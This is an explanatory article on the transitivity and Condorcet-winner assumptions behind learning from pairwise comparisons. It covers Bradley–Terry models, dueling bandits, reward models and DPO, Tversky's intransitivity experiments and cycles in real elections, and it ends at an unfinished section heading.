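# Transitivity and Condorcet-winner assumptions in learning from pairwise preferences: how they fail and what can replace them

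## What do methods that learn from pairwise comparisons assume?

In a pairwise comparison, somebody tastes, reads or looks at two items and picks the better one. Psychologists were already modelling such data in the 1920s. Today the same kind of data is used to rank chess players, choose between versions of a search engine and train language models to give answers that people like.

Methods that learn from pairwise comparisons usually aim to find the best item or rank all the items, but their data consist only of answers about pairs. They therefore have to assume something about how the answers fit together. Many assume that the answers agree, apart from some noise, with a single order. Others assume only that one item beats each of the rest. Either assumption can fail. In rock, paper, scissors, every option loses to one of the others, so there is no order and no best option. People's preferences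 between soups, films or political candidates may form the same kind of cycle.

### Comparison probabilities

Suppose a canteen cook wants to know which of three soups, A, B and C, customers like best. Each customer tastes two of the soups and names the better one. If 90 of the 100 customers who try A and B choose A, the cook can estimate that A wins this comparison with probability 0.9. The comparison probability p(i,j) is the probability that item i wins when somebody compares it with item j. Since p(i,j) and p(j,i) add up to one, the estimate for p(B,A) is 0.1. Item i *beats* item j when p(i,j) is above 1/2, even if many people prefer j.

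With several items the comparison probabilities form a matrix. Here the cook has not yet compared A with C:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.9 | ? |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **C** | ? | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The margin, m(i,j) = 2p(i,j) − 1, is often easier to work with. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for an even match. A's margin over B is 0.8 and B's over C is 0.2. Ties need a convention, and one option is to give each side half a point, as *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes. Most of the theory also assumes that the probabilities are fixed over time and that the answers are independent of one another.

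A matrix for K items holds K(K−1)/2 separate numbers, which is 3 for three soups and 4,950 for a hundred. Without assumptions, the cook would have to estimate each one and could infer nothing about A against C from the two known results. Each assumption below restricts the possible values of the missing entry.

### Why not simply ask for scores?

*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues) gives the standard reason for asking people to compare options instead of scoring them. Taste and the quality of a page of search results have no natural scale, but people can reliably say that one soup tastes better than another. If they could reliably score each soup, most of the problems with transitivity and Condorcet winners would disappear, because numbers always have an order.

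Experiments provide decent support for this. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They randomly assigned workers to give numbers or compare pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could compare the two groups' error rates. Workers who estimated distances between cities in numbers got the order wrong 46% of the time, against 17% for those who compared distances directly. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18% and 6%. The gap was much smaller for counting spelling mistakes (46% and 40%), but comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. It was also faster, although this may be partly because one comparison answers two questions.

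Scores cause trouble partly because people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of aesthetic judgements, one annotator's average score on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Judge models, which are language models that stand in for human raters, show a similar pattern. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that two judge models agreed on 87.7% of pairs when they compared answers directly and on 74.6% when they scored each answer separately. The direct comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings somewhat better, which matters because two models can agree and both be wrong.

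Each comparison yields a single bit, while a score from 0 to 100 could carry far more information, so Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only where their noise is low enough to make up for the difference. Comparisons can also be noisy. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) cites a language-model project in which raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

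*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a statistical test for whether two sets of comparisons come from the same probabilities. The researchers applied it to real data and found that direct comparisons follow different probabilities from comparisons they derived from people's ratings. This suggests that people do not compare two things by scoring each and picking the higher score, which is almost exactly the process that the most popular models of comparison data describe. The finding does not refute those models, since a formula can fit the probabilities without describing how people reach their answers, but it removes one easy reason for believing them.

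### From one overall winner to one score per item

The mildest assumption concerns only the top item. A **Condorcet winner**, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied elections, is an item w that beats every other item:

p(w,j) > 1/2 for every other item j.

There can be at most one Condorcet winner, because two would have to beat each other. Its existence does not imply transitivity, because it places no restriction on matches between the other items. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and that the cook adds a fourth soup, D, which beats each of the three with probability 0.6. D is a Condorcet winner even though the other three form a *cycle*, a set of items in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. The cycle doesn't matter to a cook who needs only one soup, unless D runs out, because none of the remaining soups beats the other two.

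**Weak stochastic transitivity** rules out cycles altogether:

if p(A,B) > 1/2 and p(B,C) > 1/2, then p(A,C) > 1/2.

If no match is exactly even, this condition is equivalent to a total order. The items can be ranked so that each beats every item below it, and the top item is the Condorcet winner. Although the condition is stated for three items, it also rules out longer cycles. Suppose a longer cycle starts with A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, those three form a cycle. If A beats C, removing B leaves a cycle that is one item shorter. Repeating this step always ends in a cycle of three, which the condition rules out.

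Weak transitivity concerns only who wins. The next two conditions concern by how much. Whenever A beats B and B beats C, **moderate stochastic transitivity** requires

p(A,C) ≥ min{p(A,B), p(B,C)},

and **strong stochastic transitivity** requires

p(A,C) ≥ max{p(A,B), p(B,C)}.

Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least as clearly as A beats B and as B beats C. Rastogi and colleagues use an equivalent definition, that a higher-ranked item does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against *every* opponent. Under strong transitivity, every other item does worst against the Condorcet winner, so comparing an item with the winner is the quickest way to eliminate it (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026, *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*). A total order alone does not guarantee this.

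The strictest assumption in common use is that each item has a single score, s, and that only the difference between two scores matters:

p(i,j) = f(s_i − s_j),

where f never decreases and f(−x) = 1 − f(x). The **Bradley–Terry model** takes f to be the logistic function:

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)).

The **Thurstone model** uses the cumulative normal distribution, Φ, instead, so that p(i,j) = Φ(s_i − s_j) when the scores are suitably scaled. Both models can be derived by assuming that a taster experiences each soup as its true score plus some random error and picks the soup with the higher total. Independent normal errors give the Thurstone model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show how errors from another bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, give Bradley–Terry. In both models, adding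 the same constant to all the scores leaves every probability unchanged, so K items need only K − 1 numbers. A hundred items therefore need 99 numbers instead of one for each of the 4,950 pairs, which largely explains the models' popularity.

Strong transitivity restricts items three at a time, and a single score also restricts them four at a time. For example, four items in the order A, B, C, D could have p(A,B) = 0.7, p(B,C) = 0.6, p(C,D) = 0.6, p(A,C) = 0.7, p(B,D) = 0.8 and p(A,D) = 0.8. Every triple satisfies strong transitivity. But p(A,B) is larger than p(C,D), so A's lead over B in score would have to be larger than C's lead over D. Adding B's lead over C to both makes A's lead over C larger than B's lead over D, so p(A,C) could not be smaller than p(B,D). It is smaller, 0.7 against 0.8, so no scores fit, whatever the function f.

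Each condition in this sequence implies all the earlier ones. The cook's missing number shows how fast they tighten. With p(A,B) = 0.9 and p(B,C) = 0.6:

| p(A,C) | Strongest form of transitivity that holds |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | none: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A |
| 0.55 | weak only, because 0.55 is below both 0.6 and 0.9 |
| 0.70 | moderate, because 0.70 is above 0.6 but below 0.9 |
| 0.95 | strong, because 0.95 is above 0.9 |

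In the Bradley–Terry model, p(A,B) and p(B,C) determine p(A,C) exactly, because the odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 9 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 1.5 to 1, then A must beat C at odds of 13.5 to 1, so p(A,C) is 13.5/14.5, or about 0.93. The Thurstone model gives about 0.94. A true value of 0.95 would satisfy strong transitivity but contradict both models, though it would take a great many comparisons to detect the difference.

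### Relaxed transitivity and the triangle inequality

Two further conditions turn up constantly in work on algorithms. **Relaxed stochastic transitivity** weakens the strong version by a factor γ of at least 1. For items in the order A, B, C, it requires

γ · m(A,C) ≥ max{m(A,B), m(B,C)}.

With γ = 1, this is strong transitivity. In the soup example, p(A,C) = 0.7 needs γ of at least 2 and p(A,C) = 0.55 needs at least 8, while no γ satisfies the condition for the cycle at p(A,C) = 0.4. Any finite set of items in strict order satisfies the condition for some γ, so the assumption excludes such a set only if it limits how large γ may be.

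Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, introduced this version because strong transitivity failed in their own data. They compared six ranking methods for a scientific archive's search engine. The best method beat the second with probability 0.55, the second beat the fourth with probability 0.56, and the best beat the fourth with probability only 0.54. This violates both strong and moderate transitivity, although differences of one or two percentage points could easily be noise. These probabilities correspond to γ = 1.5. Yue and Joachims expected γ to stay close to 1 in practice, but Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, found values of 4.85 with 16 search rankers and 47.3 with 64. The guarantee for Yue and Joachims's algorithm worsens with the seventh power of γ, by a factor of about 17 at γ = 1.5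 and about 63,000 at γ = 4.85.

Under strong transitivity, no item has a higher average probability of winning than the Condorcet winner, but this can fail when the condition is relaxed. In an example from Deb and colleagues, item 1 beats item 2 with probability 0.55 and item 3 with probability 0.8, while item 2 beats item 3 with probability 0.95. Relaxed transitivity holds with γ = 1.5, and item 1 is the Condorcet winner, but item 2 has the higher average because it beats item 3 so often. An algorithm that discards items with lower averages would therefore discard the best item.

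The **stochastic triangle inequality** works in the opposite direction. The forms of transitivity set a floor under p(A,C), and the triangle inequality sets a ceiling:

m(A,C) ≤ m(A,B) + m(B,C).

Under the triangle inequality, if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6 each, A can beat C with probability at most 0.7. (Bradley–Terry gives 0.69.) The assumption is that the better an item already is than its opponent, the less a further improvement adds to its chance of winning. In the soup example the limit is 1, so it excludes nothing. Yue and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry and the model with normal errors each satisfy both strong transitivity and the triangle inequality, which is part of why the two assumptions looked like a reasonable starting point.

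### Which methods need which assumption

| Method | Purpose | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | finding the best item while comparing | total order, strong transitivity and the triangle inequality |
| Beat the Mean | the same | total order, with relaxed transitivity and the triangle inequality for triples that include the best item |
| RUCB | the same | a Condorcet winner |
| Elo ratings | rating players | Bradley–Terry |
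| Reward models | training language models | Bradley–Terry for the answers to each prompt |
| Direct preference optimization | training language models | Bradley–Terry for the answers to each prompt |

The first three methods address the *dueling bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two items, sees only which one wins, and tries to keep its *regret* low. Regret is the total loss from choosing items worse than the best one. A typical case is a company that tests several ranking methods on live users and wants to stop showing the bad ones soon. The assumptions became weaker over time. Interleaved Filter, by Yue and colleagues, needs all three conditions, whereas RUCB, by Zoghi and colleagues, needs only a Condorcet winner. But in 2026 Deb and colleagues still rely on a strict order and the triangle inequality.

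The mathematical guarantees for these algorithms depend on the assumptions. Interleaved Filter can still run on data that violate strong transitivity, but it may do badly. In simulations by Yue and Joachims with 500 items, its regret began to grow faster than linearly with the number of items once γ reached about 1.3.

Elo ratings, used in chess, are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. In the usual logistic form, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. After each game, a player's rating changes according to how far the result differed from the prediction.

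The last two methods shape the behaviour of language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters see a prompt and two possible answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x,y). Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small, where y⁺ is the answer that the rater chose, y⁻ is the other one and σ is the logistic function:

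−log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards as the scores, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the most common objective for reward models. A second stage trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It starts from a known fact about the second stage. If π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal final model π gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Turning this round expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

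r(x,y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains that putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula yields a loss that developers can minimize directly on the raters' choices. The extra term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers. It cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the two scores, and it would not cancel otherwise. DPO therefore relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption at least as heavily as methods that train a reward model, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model itself.

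*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. Preferences are transitive, a single reward determines them, choice probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, and the rater's identity has no effect. Even if every rater followed a Bradley–Terry model, pooling raters who score the options differently would generally produce probabilities that don't fit one. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the formula as both a description of choice and an assumption about how to combine different people's preferences.

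Reward models and DPO assume transitive preferences because both give each answer a single score, and a ranking by score cannot contain a cycle. If raters really prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no amount of data or training will produce scores that reproduce all three preferences.

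## Why do preferences form cycles?

Perfectly consistent people can produce cycles. This can happen when answers from raters with different rankings are combined, when one person weighs several attributes, or when results are averaged over situations that call for different choices. The cause matters because only some cycles stop being a problem once a system can account for who is asking or what they want.

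### Pooling people who disagree

Condorcet's own example needs only three raters, here ranking the cook's soups:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1** | A | B | C |
| **Rater 2** | B | C | A |
| **Rater 3** | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 put A above B, raters 1 and 2 put B above C, and raters 2 and 3 put C above A. Each majority is two to one, so p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all 2/3, even though no rater's own ranking contains a cycle.

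More tastings don't remove the cycle, because a canteen with 3,000 customers, a third of them for each ranking, has the same three probabilities. A knockout doesn't settle which soup is best either, because the soup that joins last always wins. For example, if A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C, but if B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A.

Rankings limit how strong such a cycle can be. A customer with a ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if every customer has a ranking and the same mix of customers tastes every pair, the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. If the cook finds a probability of 0.8 for each statement, the total is 2.4, and some of the customers must be choosing in a way that no ranking explains.

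### One person weighing several attributes

A single person can produce a cycle by following a sensible-looking rule that Tversky (1969) described in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise, so she treats a gap of three points or less as a tie and lets experience decide. Suppose candidate X scores 120 and has six years of experience, Y scores 123 and has four, and Z scores 126 and has two. She prefers X to Y and Y to Z for their experience, but she prefers Z to X because Z scores six points higher.

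Tversky based an experiment on this rule. Its five gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out. Tversky expected people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbours and the better odds when comparing gambles far apart.

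Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight whose choices already tended to form cycles. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity. The first participant took the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Another participant described the threshold rule almost exactly in an interview, but when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

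A second experiment, with hypothetical college applicants, gave a similar result. Tversky again selected 15 of 36 participants, and 31% of their triples were cyclic, compared with the 20% that noisy but transitive choices would have produced.

Cycles can also arise without a threshold. Suppose somebody compares two items one attribute at a time, turns each difference into an advantage for one item and adds up the advantages. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this procedure is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if every advantage is proportional to the difference on a suitable scale for that attribute. In that case, scoring each item separately would give the same preferences. If large differences count for more than their proportional share, or small ones for less, some possible items will form a cycle. An extreme case is a rater who picks whichever answer is better on more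 attributes. If three answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity and C, A, B on tone, this single rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as in Condorcet's example but with attributes in place of voters.

#### Were Tversky's participants really inconsistent?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubted that Tversky's participants had intransitive preferences. They imagine an adviser who always meets her student at whichever place is nearest to the room where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings, and the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop rank differently by distance from each. Over a term she chooses the centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the centre, each two thirds of the time. These choices form a cycle, even though she follows a ranking at every meeting. Tversky's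 participants could have been doing something similar if their tastes shifted between trials.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different hypothesis, that every choice comes from some ranking but the ranking may change between choices. With up to five items, this is possible exactly when no three probabilities around a cycle add up to more than 2, the limit that also applies to Condorcet's raters. They call this condition the triangle inequality, but it differs from the stochastic triangle inequality on margins. Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded the limit, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain.

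They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the limit significantly, both from the same student. Their test was sensitive enough to detect about 77% of violations in simulations. The 2016 paper *Risky decision making* likewise says that the earlier evidence for systematic cycles, including Tversky's, is not decisive.

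In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed Tversky's data and four replications, comparing models that produce cycles with models that don't. A cyclic model had the strongest support for 41 of 116 participants, a total that includes 26 people whom two of the studies had screened out and for whom there are no data. For most of the 41, a model that adds up advantages explained the choices better than one that uses a threshold. Under Regenwetter and colleagues' stricter standard, the count falls to 27, only one of whom came from the unscreened experiment with 18 students.

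So a sizeable minority probably does choose in cycles between gambles that Tversky designed to produce them. How often people do so elsewhere is much less clear. Ranyard and colleagues do not claim that their model extends beyond this task, though they cite *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (Pogrebna and Butler, 2018) as evidence of systematic cycles in a different task.

Whether a person is inconsistent or merely changes ranking from day to day matters less to somebody learning from comparisons than to psychologists, because giving each option a single score fails on a cycle either way. The distinction does affect the remedy, though. For example, an algorithm that knew where the adviser had been teaching could predict every one of her choices.

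### Averaging over contexts

The adviser's cycle comes from averaging over classrooms. Experiments can accidentally produce cycles in the same way. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* warns that cyclic triples may appear when different motivations mix in one preference test, as might happen if an animal were hungry on some trials and thirsty on others.

Dice show that averaging can create a cycle even where nobody has any preferences. Take three dice, each with three numbers that appear on two faces apiece:

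| | Numbers | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| **Die A** | 2, 4, 9 | B, with probability 5/9 |
| **Die B** | 1, 6, 8 | C, with probability 5/9 |
| **Die C** | 3, 5, 7 | A, with probability 5/9 |

The higher number wins, and all three dice average 5. In the first row, A wins five of the nine equally likely combinations, because its 9 beats all three of B's numbers and its 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1.

Language models can behave like these dice. Suppose everybody agrees on one quality score for every answer, and three models differ in how their scores are distributed. For example, one is reliably average, while another is usually poor but occasionally brilliant. The models' win rates against one another can form a cycle even though the scores rank the individual answers.

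Prompts can have the same effect. A *policy*, in reinforcement learning, is a rule for choosing what to do, which here means a language model choosing an answer. Suppose three policies each answer three prompts, and all raters agree about which answers are better:

| | Best answer | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recipe** | A | B | C |
| **Poem** | B | C | A |
| **Tax question** | C | A | B |

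Policy A beats policy B on the recipe and the tax question, B beats C on the recipe and the poem, and C beats A on the poem and the tax question. Averaged over the three prompts, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. A leaderboard would therefore have no basis for ranking any of the three first.

A developer could avoid choosing among these three by training a fourth policy, D, that answers the recipe prompt as A does, the poem as B does and the tax question as C does. Against A, D ties on the recipe and wins on the other two prompts, so it wins 5/6 of the time if a tie counts as half a win. By the same calculation, it beats B and C 5/6 of the time. D is therefore a Condorcet winner, even though A, B and C still form a cycle when preferences are averaged over prompts. There is no cycle on any single prompt, so an ordinary reward model can handle this case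 because it scores answers separately for each prompt. A developer that cannot train D could get the same effect by sending each prompt to the model that answers it best.

The arithmetic is the same as for Condorcet's three raters, but the two cases differ in whether the choice can depend on what is being averaged over. A model sees the prompt, so it can adapt its answer to it, but it usually doesn't know which rater will judge that answer. If all three raters must get the same soup, no fourth option gives each of them their favourite. Personalization would remove Condorcet's cycle in the same way as D removes the one between policies, but only where people can receive different answers.

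### How likely are cycles if rankings are random?

The oldest way to estimate the chance of a cycle is to assume that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. Social choice theorists call this assumption *impartial culture*. With three candidates there are six rankings, so three voters can hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle occurs exactly when the voters hold Condorcet's three rankings, one each, or the reverse of those three. There are six ways to assign each set to the voters, so the chance is 12/216, or about 5.6%.

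The chance grows with the number of voters, but not by much. In a very large electorate the three margins around the cycle behave like normally distributed variables in which every pair has a correlation of −1/3. The probability that all three have the same sign is

1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.77%.

Adding candidates has a far bigger effect. Simulations with 25 voters give these figures:

| Candidates | Chance that nobody beats all the others |
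|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 24.2% |
| 7 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% |

A cycle somewhere below the top is even more likely. Ten candidates form 120 triples, and if each has an 8.4% chance of being cyclic, a random election contains about ten cyclic triples on average.

These numbers are pessimistic because they assume that all rankings are equally likely. Every pair of candidates is then exactly tied in the population, so any majority among the actual voters is due to chance. Suppose instead that 55% of the population prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C and 55% prefer A to C. A small group of voters could still produce a cycle by chance, but the majorities in a large group would almost always match the population's order of A, then B, then C.

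*Spatial models* build in this kind of structure by placing voters and candidates as points in a space of opinions and assuming that voters prefer whoever is closer. In one spatial model that matches real ranked ballots well, the chance of a cycle among three candidates is 5% with 100 voters, 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000. In other simulations, with 201 voters and five candidates, the chance of a cycle was 2% or less in both two and four dimensions. Cycles are also far rarer in observed elections than they would be if rankings were random. Random rankings are not the worst case, though, because an electorate split evenly between Condorcet's three rankings always has a cycle.

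### When cycles are impossible

In 1948 Duncan Black published a condition that rules out cycles. Suppose the soups differ only in spiciness, with A mild, B medium and C hot. Every customer has a favourite level and likes a soup less the further it is from that level in either direction. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. Customers can have any favourite level, as long as they all judge the soups on the same scale.

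Nobody ranks the medium soup last, because anyone moving away from a mild favourite reaches medium before hot, and anyone moving away from a hot favourite reaches medium before mild. A customer who prefers A to B must therefore have the ranking A, B, C. If A beats B, more than half of the customers have that ranking, so A also beats C, and the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A cannot occur. The opposite cycle would need C to beat B and A to beat C, but if C beats B, more than half of the customers have the ranking C, B, A, so C also beats A. The same argument applies to any three soups on the scale, so a longer menu cannot produce a cycle either. With an odd number of customers, the Condorcet winner is the median customer's favourite.

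In Condorcet's example, every soup is somebody's last choice, so none of the three can go in the middle, and no ordering along a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. Preferences about the length of an answer might well be single-peaked, with some people liking two sentences and others two pages. But answers also differ in accuracy, tone and much else, and Black's guarantee no longer applies when there is more than one dimension. Cycles are then possible, though the spatial simulations suggest they need not be common.

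### Are cycles almost certain with enough answers?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no exact ties, a reward can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. To represent them, the reward only has to make r(y) greater than r(y′) whenever more than half of the raters prefer answer y to answer y′. The size of the gap doesn't matter. Without a cycle, the answers form a ranking, and any rewards in that order meet this condition.

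Next they assume that each of m raters independently draws a random ranking of n answers, where m and n are at least 3, and show that

probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The quantity that grows here is n, the number of answers. The number of raters can stay at three.

Cycles become more likely as the number of answers grows, because more triples can form one. With three raters, any three answers have a 1 in 18 (5.6%) chance of forming a cycle. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate triples, and the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰, or 56%. With 300 answers, there are a hundred separate triples, and the chance falls to about 0.3%. The true probability of avoiding a cycle is lower, because this calculation ignores all the other triples.

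Liu and colleagues then relax the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. In the *Luce model*, every answer has a positive weight, λ. A rater draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then draws a second the same way from the remaining answers, and so on. As long as the weights stay between two fixed limits, cycles still become almost certain as n grows, though the constants now depend on those limits and on m. The probability of a Condorcet winner also falls toward zero, but more slowly. With three raters, it falls roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many answers.

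From this they conclude that reward-based training cannot fully capture human preferences. The theorem is correct, but its model gives little support for that conclusion about a large population. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen rater prefers answer i to answer j with probability

p(i,j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ),

which is precisely the Bradley–Terry model with scores log λ. If the weights are all different, the population as a whole has no cycles, and a reward model could represent its preferences perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few people. Take three answers with weights 4, 2 and 1. Three raters produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, but with 101 raters the chance is below one in a thousand. It takes more than a glance at the data to tell such accidents from real cycles.

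The model also leaves out the most obvious source of real cycles, which is groups that want different things, as in Condorcet's example. All of its raters draw their rankings from the same distribution. A population that mixed several groups, each with its own weights, could have cycles that persist however many people take part, but the theorem doesn't establish how often this would happen.

A language model can produce a practically unlimited variety of answers to any prompt, so it isn't absurd to let n, the number of answers, grow. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually rank only a few, and with so few answers a cycle is no longer almost certain. In a simulation closer to the case of a large population, they took three answers and drew the shares of people holding each of the six rankings at random, with every possible mix equally likely. About 6% of the mixes gave a cycle.

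## How often do real votes and ratings lack an option that beats all others?

Large public elections almost always have a Condorcet winner, but about a quarter of small online polls do not. The largest set of counts comes from *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026). *BallotRank* tests a new voting method on ranked ballots from elections in three countries and from polls on the Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS), a free website where anyone can run a ranked poll.

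| Data | Contests | Average voters | Average options | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Australian elections** | 328 | 48,475 | 6 | 0 |
| **US ranked-choice elections** | 538 | 70,794 | 5 | 2 (0.4%) |
| **Scottish council elections** | 1,070 | 5,125 | 7 | 14 (1.3%) |
| **Online polls (CIVS)** | 22,309 | 27 | 10 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The US data consist of 510 local, state and federal elections and 28 officer elections at the American Psychological Association. The Scottish data include almost every council election from 2012, 2017 and 2022.

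The averages for the online polls come from *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025), which used a slightly larger selection of the CIVS polls and found no Condorcet winner in 6,050 of 22,477. It also found none in 2 of 458 US elections and in 1 of 364 political elections from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Todd and Volić probably used some of the same elections, so the agreement is more a check on the counting than evidence from new cases.

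The Australian data contain no cycles, but they start in 2018 for the state of Victoria and so miss a probable cycle in the Melbourne seat of Prahran in 2014. The Greens candidate beat the Liberal there by fewer than 300 votes, and the Liberal would have beaten Labor by 25. Labor would very likely have beaten the Greens, though nobody counted the votes for that pairing.

Most of these elections in Scotland fill several seats, so a missing Condorcet winner matters less. In West Garioch, Aberdeenshire, in 2022, three of the eight candidates formed a cycle, and each beat the other five. Those three won the ward's three seats.

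Even when a Condorcet winner exists, the voting method may not elect it. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, Nick Begich would have beaten either of his main rivals head to head, but he was eliminated first because he had the fewest first-choice votes of the three.

### Why do small online polls look so different?

The number of voters seems to matter most. Ding and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in 205 of 974 polls (21%) from another website, Stable Voting. These polls averaged about five options, like the US elections, but fewer than nine voters.

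Within CIVS, too, cycles are rarer in larger polls. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, earlier analysed 10,354 of its nonpolitical polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. The last figure is close to the one for Scottish councils. Size may not explain the whole drop, because people may use big polls for different kinds of question. Todd and Volić's 26.4% is higher than all three figures, probably because it includes the smallest polls and because a draw can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle.

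Draws are common in small groups. If opinion in the wider population is evenly divided between two options, 10 voters will split 5–5 about 25% of the time and 30 voters will split 15–15 about 14% of the time. For 70,000 voters, the chance of an exact draw is 0.3%. A Condorcet winner must beat every other option, so a single draw disqualifies an option. Small groups are also more likely to produce a cycle by chance.

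When a poll has more options, a Condorcet winner must win more pairwise comparisons. The CIVS polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged 33 votes and 9 options. Together with the averages for all polls, this implies that the polls without one averaged about 10 votes and 12 options. Even so, real polls have a Condorcet winner much more often than random rankings of ten options would.

### A cycle in Oakland

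In November 2022, about 26,400 voters in Oakland, California, ranked three candidates for a seat on the school board. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, worked out the three head-to-head results from the ballots:

| Result | Votes | Margin, m |
|---|---|---|
| **Manigo beats Hutchinson** | 11,370 to 11,322 | 0.002 |
| **Hutchinson beats Resnick** | 12,421 to 12,165 | 0.010 |
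| **Resnick beats Manigo** | 12,352 to 11,753 | 0.025 |

In Condorcet's example with three raters, every margin is 0.33. In this election the largest is 0.025, and the cycle exists only because Manigo beat Hutchinson by 48 votes. If 25 of the people who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had preferred Hutchinson, Hutchinson would have beaten both rivals.

The cycle also depends on how one reads incomplete ballots. McCune treats candidates whom a voter left unranked as tied, so the 3,740 people who ranked only Resnick don't count in the match between Manigo and Hutchinson. That is nearly 80 times the winning margin in that match. Todd and Volić get slightly different margins from the same election (46, 299 and 557 votes), perhaps because they handled irregular ballots differently, but they find the same cycle.

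Because of the cycle, a small software error changed which candidate won the count. Oakland eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots on to the next choice. The software at first ignored 235 usable ballots on which the first choice was blank or a write-in. This put Hutchinson last, so he was eliminated and Resnick beat Manigo. With the right setting, Manigo was last by 37 votes, and Hutchinson beat Resnick. As in the knockout between the cook's soups, the winner depended on the order of the matches.

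The other US case, the 2021 city council election in Minneapolis's Ward 2, was also extremely close. Among roughly 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Voters could rank only three of the five candidates, and McCune notes that the cycle might have disappeared if they could have ranked all five.

### Strict and weak Condorcet winners

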